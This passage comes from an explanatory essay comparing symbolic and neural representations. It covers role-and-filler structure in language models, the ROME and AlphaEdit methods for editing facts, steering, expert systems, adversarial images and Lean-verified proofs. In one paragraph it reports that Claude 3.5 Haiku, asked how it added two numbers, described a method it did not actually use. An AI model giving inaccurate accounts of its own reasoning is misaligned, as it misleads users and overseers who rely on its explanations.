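Moving "popular" from fifth place to eighth might change only how the model represents word order, not grammar. The team checked this with pairs of sentences in which the same move has different grammatical effects. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", the adjective moves from the subject phrase to the object, "the librarian". In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", it also moves to "the librarian", which here is part of a phrase describing the object.

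If the vectors represented word order alone, an edit made for one sentence should work on the other. With prepositional phrases like these, the exchanged edits succeeded at most 7% of the time. With relative clauses, they sometimes succeeded much more often, 61% of the time in one case. The model evidently represents grammatical position, with some word order mixed in.

The edits seem to counter Fodor and McLaughlin's objection that a constituent that is only part of a vector sum can't have effects. Subtracting the part for one word and adding the part for another changes the output much as changing the word would. It is hard to see what more a part of a sum could do to count as having effects, though a defender of the objection could still say that only the whole vector acts on the next layer.

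### Combinations that the formula had not seen

The formula could also fit a network that has no systematic code, by learning one vector for "cats as subject" and an unrelated one for "dogs as subject". To test this, McCoy and colleagues built an artificial network with a random vector for every such pair. The formula fitted that network well on pairs it had been trained on but failed completely on new ones.

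So they repeated their tests, leaving out some letter-position pairs when they fitted the formula. For example, C might never appear as the third letter. If the network combines letters and positions systematically, the formula can still give the missing vector, based on C in other positions and other letters in third position. If not, it can do no better than random assignment of the unplaced letters to the remaining positions, which would be correct half the time with two unseen pairs and one time in six with three.

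The formula passed this test for almost all the networks, including all seven language models at their middle layers. With GPT-OSS, it passed on every task except arithmetic. In the runs the team used to tune the method, where each problem had two unseen pairs, it scored 94% on syllogisms and close to 100% on programs and sentences, but only 43% on arithmetic.

These results depended on how the team fitted the formula. They added a penalty that encourages the filler and role vectors to use few dimensions, which leaves less room for a separate vector for every pair. In tuning runs on three of the language models, the penalty raised the score from zero to between 86% and 90%. The penalty applies only to the formula, so it can't create order in the language models' vectors, but an analysis without it would have missed the structure.

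### How far the fit can take a reader

The researchers chose the roles themselves, so a reader can't apply DISCOVER to an unfamiliar vector and recover its structure. The formula may also include distinctions that the network doesn't use. For example, a formula that counts positions from both ends would fit a network that counts only from the left, because the extra information can go unused. A good fit therefore suggests that the formula includes what the network needs for the task, but it may include more. The fit also can't distinguish between several rival schemes for combining vectors, because they are all special cases of the formula.

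The tasks were also unusually tidy. The sentences came from templates, and McCoy and colleagues note that a simple symbolic program could do every task perfectly. The roles in 7 + −6 × 3 are easy to list, but there is no agreed list of roles for a joke or an apology.

The formula describes what the model represents about its input, not how it produces the answer. For arithmetic, it specifies which numbers and operators occur and where, but it doesn't explain how GPT-OSS uses its weights to do the multiplication.

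Structured vectors don't guarantee systematic behaviour either. In a 2020 study by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest how this could happen in a network with structured vectors. In Word2Vec, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is supposed to come close to "queen", though other researchers have questioned how well this works. If "queen" had never appeared in the training data, training would not have moved its vector to the right place. A network might similarly arrange the combinations seen in training into an orderly pattern but fail to extend it to new ones.

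This test differs from the one with missing pairs, in which the network was trained on every pair and some pairs were left out only when fitting the formula. The missing-pairs results show that the learned vectors have a regular pattern, but not that the network can handle words in positions where they never appeared in training, which is the ability Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about.

### Other mechanisms that resemble symbol processing

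Like DISCOVER, *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) gives evidence of role-and-filler structure in transformers. It uses a new kind of probe to read similar information out of a transformer's vectors. Other research looks at how models process symbols. The simplest example involves attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one token's vector to another's. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes what one type, the induction head, does with a text such as "I always enjoyed visiting Aunt Sally… Aunt". The head matches the second "Aunt" with the first, finds the word that followed, and copies "Sally" forward as a prediction. The same head can do this with other words, so its behaviour resembles a rule with variables: if A came before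 B earlier, expect B after A.

Yukang Yang and colleagues describe a more abstract form of symbolic structure in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave models sequences of arbitrary tokens that followed a pattern such as ABA or ABB. Some attention heads in the early layers replaced each token with something like a variable, based on which other tokens it matched. Heads in the middle layers predicted the next variable in the pattern, and later heads looked up the token that variable stood for. This comes close to symbol manipulation as Smolensky defined it, but the task was very simple.

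In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), Yiwei Wu, Atticus Geiger and Raphaël Millière studied how a small transformer learned to find the value of a variable in programs where one variable could refer to another, as in a = 5, b = a, c = b. At first it guessed one of the numbers in the program. It then learned a shortcut that favoured variables assigned early on, and only later learned to follow the chain of assignments. So the same architecture can rely on a shortcut at one stage of training and a general method at another.

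Larger models don't always use a single method of binding, though an ordinary program would need only one. Given a list of what several people love, in which Ann loves pie, a model could find Ann's favourite by its position in the list. Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues, in *Mixing Mechanisms* (2026), found that models do this, but that the method becomes unreliable for items in the middle of long lists. The models also used the word "Ann" to look up "pie", and they used a more direct pointer to the answer. A description combining all three methods predicted the models' choices with 95% agreement.

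Arithmetic provides the clearest evidence against a hidden textbook procedure. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the answer, another computed its last digit from the 6 and the 9, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the school method of carrying the one. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that other language models use a "bag of heuristics", made up of neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern and favour the answers that fit it.

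This could be related to DISCOVER's failure on unseen combinations in arithmetic, because a model that relies on many special patterns may not represent a digit the same way in every position. Nobody seems to have tested the connection, though, and the studies used different models.

A model's behaviour can also show that it has learned something less general than a rule. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell asked people and several GPT models to complete letter patterns using an alphabet whose order had been shuffled. A symbolic program that takes the order as an input would be unaffected. People coped fairly well, while the models' accuracy dropped sharply. The finding suggests that a network can do well on a familiar version of a task without a general rule. It is weaker evidence that current models lack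 such a rule, because the models tested are now several generations old.

### What becomes of Smolensky's claim

In 1988 Smolensky called it "far from clear" that networks had enough computational power for high-level cognition, a doubt that language models have largely removed. The evidence on his subsymbolic hypothesis, that complete and precise accounts of intuitive processing are generally tractable only below the level of concepts, is more mixed. For six tasks, a formula about words and their roles closely reproduced GPT-OSS's accuracy, which is far better than a rough qualitative summary. But these tasks have explicit rules, so one would expect such a description to work best on them. The experiments did not cover fluent everyday skill, which is what the hypothesis was about.

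McCoy and colleagues believe the results support Smolensky's middle position, which they call limitivism. On this view, networks approach symbol systems in some limit but realise them only approximately. One of their reasons is that the edits worked 90.3% of the time, not 100%. This is weak evidence, because the edits would also sometimes fail in a perfectly symbolic network if the researchers had chosen slightly wrong roles or fitted the formula imperfectly.

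McCoy and colleagues have a better argument, based on the vectors for full stops. The second network had learned to reconstruct complicated sentences from GPT-OSS's own vectors, yet it got 71% exactly right from them, compared with 96% from the formula's vectors. They conclude that the network had learned to rely on a symbolic structure that is noisy in the model's vectors and clean in the formula's. But there is a less ambitious explanation. The vector for a full stop probably also contains information that the formula leaves out, such as predictions about the next sentence. This information would be noise to someone reconstructing the previous sentence, but not to the model.

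The difference matters for Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma. If the departures from the formula are only noise, they could reasonably call the network a slightly faulty implementation of a symbol system. If the departures help the model, for instance by representing how plausible or idiomatic a phrase is, then the symbols leave out part of the explanation. McCoy and colleagues lean towards the second possibility, since much of natural language seems to be a matter of degree, but they leave the question to future work. One test would be to replace a model's vectors with the formula's while it processes ordinary prose and see what errors result, though this would first require a list of roles for such prose.

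## Changing what a system knows by hand

The edits to GPT-OSS changed how the model represented one sentence, and they stopped mattering once the model had finished with that sentence. People often want a more lasting change. Suppose a company called Acme moves its headquarters from Leeds to Lyon. A knowledge base, which stores facts along with rules for drawing conclusions from them, might contain these lines:

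headquarters(Acme) = Leeds

country(Leeds) = United Kingdom

country(Lyon) = France

IF headquarters(*x*) = *y* AND country(*y*) = *z*, THEN *x* is based in *z*

If someone replaces "Leeds" with "Lyon" in the first line, the program infers that Acme is based in France. Any other rule that uses that line, such as one that picks a tax form, will also use the new city.

A language model has no such line. It learned about Acme from phrases like "the Leeds firm Acme" and "Acme, a British company". Training on each phrase slightly changed a huge number of weights, and the same weights help produce answers about other firms.

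### What a good edit has to do

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, list four properties by which researchers judge an edit. For Acme's move they come to this:

- reliability: when someone asks where Acme has its headquarters, the model answers "Lyon";
- generalization: it gives the same answer to "Which city is Acme run from?";
- portability: it uses the new fact in reasoning, for instance to name the country Acme is based in;
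- locality: its other answers stay as they were, including those about Acme's founder and about other firms in Leeds.

Deciding which other facts an edit should change takes some thought. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives the example of an edit that assigns the musician Prince a different sibling. The model should then give the new sibling's profession when asked what Prince's sibling does. It should also name the new sibling when asked who the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records is, since Prince founded the label. Its answer about Prince's mother should stay the same. Other cases are less clear. For example, nobody can tell from Acme's move alone whether its staff in Leeds kept their jobs.

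Some of this is easier for a knowledge base. It doesn't have to generalize across wordings if it accepts questions in only one notation, and it draws only the consequences that somebody wrote rules for. A language model has to handle any wording and any consequence a user thinks of.

### Writing one fact into the weights

The best-known editing method is ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for the place where a model recalls a fact, using a procedure called causal tracing:

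1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", while the researchers record all its hidden vectors.
2. They run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually spoils the answer.
3. They repeat the noisy run many times, each time restoring one of the recorded vectors, and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer in GPT-2 XL by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward layers.

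Meng and colleagues therefore treated a table of weights *W* in one such layer as a memory. A vector *k*, the key, goes in and stands for the subject. A vector *Wk*, the value, comes out and carries what the model recalls about it. To store a new fact, they choose the value *v* that should come out and replace *W* with

*W*′ = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

The key *k* is the layer's activation for the name "Acme", averaged over various random openings placed before it. A short optimisation finds a *v* that makes the model output "Lyon" while changing as little as possible how it continues "Acme is a". The correction *v* − *Wk* is what the layer should return minus what it returns now. *C* summarises which keys are common in ordinary text, and multiplying by its inverse steers the change away from them. The denominator scales the change so that the new table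 returns exactly *v* for Acme. The update is called rank-one because it is one column of numbers multiplied by one row.

To see what *C* does, suppose Acme's key is (1, 0) and a rival firm's key is (0.6, 0.8). If *C* were the identity table, which treats all directions alike, the rival would receive 60% of the correction meant for Acme, and the model might well move the rival to Lyon too. But suppose the rival's key is common in ordinary text, so that *C* is the identity plus nine times the outer product of the rival's key with itself. Then *C*⁻¹*k* is (0.676, −0.432), and the rival receives only 9% of the correction, which is not zero because the two keys overlap.

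In their main test, Meng and colleagues inserted false facts into GPT-2 XL, for example that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The table shows how often, as a percentage of cases, the model preferred the answer it should give after the edit.

| Method | The edited prompt | Rephrased prompts | Similar subjects that should not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
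| Further training on the new fact | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Further training with limits on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

The main alternative to ROME is further training, which is how the model learned its facts. Unrestricted training also changed the model's answers about similar people, and limiting the training to prevent this often made the edit fail on rephrased prompts. ROME did well in both respects. But it edits a fact in only one direction, so changing "The Space Needle is the landmark in Seattle" leaves "The landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" unchanged. The edited model also generated false details about Curie's past to fit his new career, including a claim that he invented the first vaccine.

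### Where to edit

Meng and colleagues reported that edits worked best at roughly the layers and the token that causal tracing had identified, and took this as evidence that they had found where facts are stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues questioned that inference. They compared tracing and editing results fact by fact, and found that tracing did not help identify the best layer to edit when overwriting a given fact. Some layers were better for editing than others, regardless of where tracing had located the fact.

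An edit can work at a layer other than the one that stores the fact, because every layer adds its output to the same running vector. If an early layer contributes "Leeds", a later one can be edited to contribute enough "Lyon" to outweigh it, even though the old fact is still in the weights. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where a fact was stored. In a knowledge base, by contrast, you change an address by editing the line that stores it.

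### Tests closer to ordinary use

The scores in the table compare only the old answer with the new one. Yang and colleagues tested six editing methods under more realistic conditions, using questions that a model had got wrong. On Llama 2 7B, the edited model answered 38.5% of them correctly on average, whereas earlier papers had reported around 96%. Two methods that scored 1% and 22% lower that average. ROME scored 59%, and a form of further training scored 61%.

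Much of the difference came from how earlier researchers ran their tests. They fed the model the correct answer word by word as it wrote, so one mistake couldn't lead to another, and they cut off its answer at the length of the correct one. When Yang and colleagues let an edited Llama 3 8B finish its answers, ROME's score fell from 95% to 48%. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model replied "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and kept repeating the name.

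Facts also change continually, so an editing method has to work over many edits. After 1,000 edits in a row to each of three models, ROME's edits gave the right answer 0.1% of the time. Further training got between 23% and 53% of the edited answers right, but left at most 20% of the unrelated answers intact. A method called GRACE, which stores its edits separately, left the unrelated answers intact but got only about 2% of the edited ones right.

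The small spillovers from the rank-one update may be one reason for the collapse. If each edit disturbs some other fact by 1% of a typical correction, in a random direction, then 1,000 edits disturb it by about 32% of a typical correction. The disturbed facts include those written by earlier edits. Yang and colleagues applied five batches of 20 edits with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can write many facts at once. The first batch worked well at first but deteriorated sharply as later batches were added.

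Newer methods have done much to prevent this. AlphaEdit restricts each update to directions that leave the layer's output unchanged for a large set of protected keys. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, made 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B. On one standard set of questions, 94% of AlphaEdit's edits took effect, compared with 2% of ROME's. Yang and colleagues found this kind of score too generous, but the scoring is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

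### Consequences that don't follow

In Huang and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit changed the target fact 99.2% of the time but scored only 43.2% on questions that combine the new fact with another one. They also tested five methods on an older model, GPT-J. On average, about 63% of the related facts that should have changed did so, and about 65% of the facts that should have stayed the same were lost.

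A likely reason is that the model stores some consequences of a fact separately instead of deriving them when asked. Its training text contained "Acme, a British company" as well as "the Leeds firm Acme", so it may have stored the country separately from the city. If so, editing the city doesn't change the country. A knowledge base has the same problem if someone enters "Acme is based in the United Kingdom" as a separate fact. Database designers avoid such duplicates, but nothing in a network's training discourages them.

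Huang and colleagues' own method starts from two lists: related facts that should change, which a program generates using logical rules, and facts to protect. It then plans all the changes together, and makes no edit if the plan looks too risky. This raised the score on combined questions to 58.2%, but lowered the score on the edited fact from 99.2% to 96.2%. The competing methods received the same kind of lists. Even with explicit rules to work out what should follow from an edit, the best of these methods still failed on about two in five combined questions.

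### Adding a direction to the hidden vectors

Instead of changing weights, one can change the hidden vectors while the model runs. This is called steering, and in its simplest form it is

*h*′ = *h* + α*w*

where *h* is a hidden vector, *w* is the direction for some concept, and α sets the strength. The direction can come from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. It can also be a difference in means, which is the average hidden vector for texts that contain the concept minus the average for texts that don't.

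Steering is too blunt to change a single fact, such as Acme's location. Adding a direction for Lyon at every token would make the model bring up Lyon even when someone asks for a soup recipe. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet claimed to be the bridge. Steering is better suited to changing topic, tone or general behaviour, which users can also request in a prompt.

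*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 500 concepts with two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction, and being fluent. The response's score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the score 0.

| Method | Average score |
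|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| Further training (best version) | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both detection and steering | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder entry | 0.165 |

As with facts, the best direction for detecting a concept in a network may not be a good one for steering the network. A linear probe was among the best detectors, scoring 0.940 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, but its direction scored only 0.098 for steering.

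The result for sparse autoencoders depended partly on which entries the researchers chose. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), by Dana Arad and colleagues, distinguishes entries that respond to a concept in the input from entries that affect the output, and few do both. Choosing entries by their effect on the output nearly tripled the steering scores. In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), Jørgensen and Hansen labelled entries by matching them with the tags users gave their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Steering with these labels scored close to further training with LoRA but below prompting.

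Jørgensen and Hansen think it is somewhat unfair to compare steering with prompting, because developers train these models to follow prompts. They still call steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful in research than in products. The unfairness hardly matters to someone who just wants the change. As with McCarthy's rule about the letter Q, a user can type "Acme's headquarters are now in Lyon". The sentence has to be in the prompt each time, so a developer might keep the address in a database and have a program insert it, which makes the part of the system that people edit by hand symbolic again.

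### When one rule disables another

Changing a line in a knowledge base is easy, but in a large one it is hard to know what else will change. Suppose a program deals with customers by the first rule that applies:

1. IF the customer is based abroad, THEN send the export forms.
2. IF the customer has more than 250 staff, THEN assign an account manager.

Acme, which has 400 staff, loses its account manager the day it moves to Lyon. Nobody changed the second rule, and the program reports no error.

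Contradictions can be worse. If another department has entered "Acme is based in the United Kingdom", and a rule allows each company only one country, the knowledge base is inconsistent. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction. The program may also have saved conclusions it drew before Acme moved. In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, which records the reasons for each conclusion so that a program can withdraw it when a reason no longer holds.

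Changing a system's rules by hand can be a lot of work, even when anyone can read any single rule. Elliot Soloway and colleagues reported in 1987 that XCON, a program the Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its computers, had grown to some 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year. They treated its maintenance as a serious problem.

Some rules also contain conditions whose purpose isn't stated. In 1983 William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN, discussed a meningitis rule that applied to alcoholics over the age of 17. The age condition came before the alcohol condition to stop the program from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic. An editor who removed the age condition as medically irrelevant would have learned of the mistake only when a doctor complained.

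Such systems lack what McCarthy called elaboration tolerance. His later paper with that title calls a formalism elaboration tolerant to the extent that people can conveniently modify what it expresses to take account of new phenomena or changed circumstances. His main example was the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat for two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Programs often describe the situation with three numbers, for the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. Allowing three people in the boat then means changing one number. Adding that only one of the missionaries can row takes one extra sentence in English, but the programmer has to start again with a new description, because the three numbers don't distinguish that missionary from the others.

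Acme's move was an easy case because it put a new value in an existing slot. If the company had headquarters in both cities, someone would have to review every rule that expects a single city.

In his *Notes on Proper Treatment of Connectionism (PTC)* (1988), McCarthy wrote that neural networks seemed to address only the kind of brittleness that partial conclusions can relieve, not a lack of elaboration tolerance. A prompt can now supply the extra sentence about the missionary, but editing a model's weights to the same effect is harder.

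### How much better tools could do

In the same notes, McCarthy described a thought experiment that helps separate the representation from the tools. He imagined an ordinary computer with holographic memory, in which no item has its own location but programs can still address the memory in the usual way. He concluded that "mere lack of localization doesn't amount to much," since a programmer would notice no difference.

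If he is right, a fact is hard to edit because a network has no built-in operation that replaces one item and leaves the others alone, not because the fact is spread over many weights. ROME's key, which works as a rough address for a subject, is an attempt to supply such an operation. AlphaEdit's results after 2,000 edits suggest that much of the earlier damage came from crude editing methods.

Training can also make a network easier to edit by hand. Oskin reports that edits to the units of his legible transformer were 50 to 184 times more local in the deep layers than edits to a conventional network's neurons. His "A and B" units also let an editor change something narrower, such as "Acme and headquarters" instead of everything to do with Acme. Since the model predicts text about as well as a conventional one, some of the difficulty seems to come from how training usually arranges the content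 rather than from the use of numbers as such. The locality figures are his own, though, and they concern side effects, so they don't show that editing a fact would also update what follows from it.

The representation itself seems to matter most when changing one fact means that others must change too. The rule about countries records that Acme's country depends on its city, so a program can find everything that has to change. A trained network may hold the city, the country and the tax office as separate associations, with no record that one depends on another. A better method of editing the weights would not supply that record. Someone would have to work out the dependencies outside the network, as Huang and colleagues do with their rules, or train networks to derive such facts when asked.

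## How each kind of representation serves perception and reasoning

Acme's move was easy to record because the knowledge base already had entries for Acme and Lyon and a rule connecting cities with countries. Somebody had described that part of the world in symbols before the program ran. A program that processes photographs has to produce its own description from the brightness of pixels. Symbolic programs were never good at this, although for a long time they seemed to be the only programs that could reason.

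### Why nobody could write the rules for a cat

A programmer who wants to recognise cats might begin with this:

IF it has pointed ears AND whiskers AND fur AND a long tail AND a short muzzle, THEN it is a cat

Suppose each condition is visible in 90% of cat photographs, independently of the others. All five are then visible in only 59%. If the programmer accepts any four of the five, the rule covers 92% of cats, but it also accepts foxes, which lack only the short muzzle. The programmer could instead give the muzzle three points and every other condition one, and require a total of five. A fox scores 4 and is rejected, but so is a cat seen from behind, which shows only its ears, fur and tail and scores 3. The programmer can keep adding conditions and adjusting points, but the rule already adds up weighted evidence and compares the total with a threshold, much as a neuron does, except that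 a person chooses the weights.

The words in the rule are a bigger obstacle. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and no single number represents an ear. Someone would have to write another rule defining "pointed ear" in terms of edges, and another defining edges in terms of pixels, with exceptions for lighting, angle and anything blocking the view. Many of the numbers change if the cat moves even slightly. People can't supply the missing rules by introspection, because recognising a cat is tacit knowledge of the sort Polanyi described.

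Graded numbers are also less sensitive to poor measurements than true-or-false conditions. Suppose a rule requires "pointed ears", which counts as true when an ear detector reads at least 0.5. If a little blur lowers the reading from 0.52 to 0.49, the condition becomes false and the rule no longer applies. In a weighted sum, the same blur lowers the total by 0.03 times that detector's weight. Combining many detectors helps further, because independent errors partly cancel. If each of 100 detectors has a typical independent error of 0.3, their average has a typical error of 0.03.

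### From interviews to training data

Even when experts could state rules, collecting them was slow. Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of the early work on expert systems at Stanford, called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck in the late 1970s.

MYCIN's evaluation shows how good the results could be once somebody had done the collecting. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979), Victor Yu and colleagues gathered ten treatment plans for each of ten meningitis cases. One came from MYCIN, one was the treatment the patient had received, and the rest came from five Stanford specialists, two doctors in training and a medical student. Eight outside specialists judged the plans without knowing that a computer had produced any of them. They found MYCIN's plans acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the Stanford specialists and 30% for the student. Ten cases are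 too few to show that MYCIN was better than the specialists, but it evidently performed at a similar level. MYCIN received every case in words and numbers, after people had examined the patient and done the microscopy.

Common sense has proved harder to write down than medical knowledge. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) describes Cyc, a project the computer scientist Doug Lenat began in 1984 to express everyday knowledge in logic. Cyc can infer that seeing your daughter would make you smile, given that daughters are children, parents love their children, and people smile when they see someone they love. It now holds more than 25 million such statements. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling objects that rules like these have many exceptions, since not everyone loves their children, and thinks turning common sense into mathematics is "almost surely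 a bad idea".

A network avoids the bottleneck because people only have to label examples, which they can do without knowing how they recognise what is in them. The turning point was the 2012 round of a contest based on ImageNet. Contestants had about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories to train on, and their programs could make five guesses for each new picture. The network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton describe in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

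The runner-up had also learned from the photographs, though the contest is often described as a victory of networks over rules. The main difference was that people had designed the runner-up's features, such as summaries of the edges in each patch of the picture, while the network had learned its own. The contest showed that machines could find better visual features than experts could design, though people often can't name the features that machines find.

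### What learned perception gets wrong

Training rewards any feature that predicts the label, even one that people would consider irrelevant. Robert Geirhos and colleagues, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), made pictures with the outline of one thing and the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named one of the two things, they went by shape 96% of the time. A standard network did so only 22% of the time, and called the cat an elephant. It had apparently learned to rely on texture because texture was enough to do well on ImageNet.

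Larger models rely much less on texture as a shortcut. Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported in 2023 that a vision model with 22 billion weights went by shape rather than texture 87% of the time. Other shortcuts may remain undetected, because researchers can test only for the ones they think of.

The other well-known weakness is sensitivity to tiny, deliberately chosen changes. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Ian Goodfellow and colleagues took a photograph that a network classified as a panda with 58% confidence. After they changed each pixel value by less than 1% of its range, the network classified the picture as a gibbon with 99% confidence. People can't see the difference between the two pictures.

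The code's tolerance of noise and its failure here both follow from the way a neuron adds up its inputs. Suppose a neuron adds up all 150,528 numbers with weights of 0.01 or −0.01, and every number changes by 0.007. If the changes are randomly up or down, most of them cancel, and the total typically moves by about 0.03. If an attacker raises every number with a positive weight and lowers every number with a negative one, nothing cancels and the total moves by 10.5. A real network isn't a single sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that it is close enough to one for this to explain most of the effect.

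Training networks on such altered pictures helps a good deal but doesn't solve the problem. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, an ordinary network gets almost nothing right under a standard attack that may change each number in a picture by about 3% of its range. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues raised accuracy to 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Laws and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They also found that people were right only about 90% of the time on pictures altered this way, since some no longer clearly showed the original object. The remaining gap between networks and people is therefore about 16 percentage points rather than 26.

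### What symbols add to reasoning

Once something has turned a picture into symbols, rules become very useful. Consider this one:

IF *x* is a parent of *y* AND *y* is a parent of *z*, THEN *x* is a grandparent of *z*

The variables can stand for anyone, including people whose names are new to the program, and the rule is as reliable on its thousandth use as on its first. Long chains of reasoning need this reliability. If each step is right 99% of the time, a 100-step argument is right throughout only 37% of the time. If each step is right 99.9% of the time, that rises to 90%.

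Discrete tokens also stop small errors from building up. If a circuit treats every value above 0.5 as a 1, a reading of 0.93 becomes exactly 1 before the next step uses it. A vector that picks up a random error of 1% at each step will typically be off by 10% after a hundred steps, unless the network has learned to correct the errors. So the sensitivity to small differences that makes graded codes good at perception can make a long calculation less accurate.

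Combining the two can greatly reduce the number of training examples needed. Scientific American describes a system by the researcher Jiayuan Mao that uses a network to recognise objects in a scene and a symbolic program to answer questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. Mao says that a network alone needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, while her combination needs a tenth as many and still reaches 92% with a hundredth. The saving is plausible because nobody has to teach the program what "behind" implies separately for every pair of objects. But these scenes contain only things like rubber balls and glass cubes, so the relevant concepts could be listed in advance.

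### Proofs that strangers can check

Symbols also let people check reasoning without trusting whoever produced it. Mathematicians increasingly do this with Lean, a programming language in which both a theorem and its proof are code. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones, whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof.

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, turned this into a method of training. Thomas Hubert and colleagues describe it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025):

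1. A language model translated about a million ordinary mathematics problems into some 80 million statements in Lean.
2. A network proposed possible next steps in a proof, and a search program explored the most promising ones.
3. Lean accepted or rejected each attempt, and the successful proofs became new training material for the network.

The translations did not all have to be faithful, since AlphaProof could still practise on a mistranslated problem. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry. Together with a separate geometry program, it earned 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof took up to three days per problem, and people had translated the contest questions into Lean by hand.

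A year later, experimental language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points while writing in ordinary prose. A network can evidently produce correct proofs without a formal language, but people had to read and mark them, which is practical for six problems but not for hundreds. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. A referee who spent a week on each would need nearly 14 years to read them all. Many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI says the rest could contain errors.

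The most striking case came the next month. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's Claude model. This conjecture from 1859 concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. His proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person more than five years to read at ten seconds a line, without sleep. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. (Mathlib is the shared library of formal mathematics on which the proof depends.) The statement gives four grounds:

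- specialists had already vetted Mathlib's formal version of the hypothesis;
- dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same result;
- two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is Mathlib's version and not some other one;
- several proof checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Two of those checkers have formal proofs that they can't accept a false argument, provided standard set theory is sound. The certificate covers the original hypothesis. Alpöge also claims a more general result.

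Software could do all of this except vet the definitions. If Mathlib had defined the wrong function under the name of Riemann's, every checker would still have accepted the proof, but the theorem would have been about a different function. McDermott's complaint about labels applies here too, but only to a few definitions that people can read in an afternoon.

Yet the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human fully understands the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge says that Claude often "outpaced" him and made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. As with the proof about Pythagorean triples, the result became public and certain through a symbolic text before people could understand it. Mathematicians have more hope of understanding this one, because a Lean library consists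 of definitions and intermediate theorems that may turn out to be meaningful to them.

OpenAI claimed in September 2026 to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that many people find the result credible but nobody has formally recognised it.

### Can networks reason abstractly?

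For decades, critics argued that neural networks recognise patterns but can't work out an abstract rule and apply it to something new. This opinion was still common in 2025, when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members whether neural networks alone would be enough to match human intelligence and the vast majority said no, according to Scientific American.

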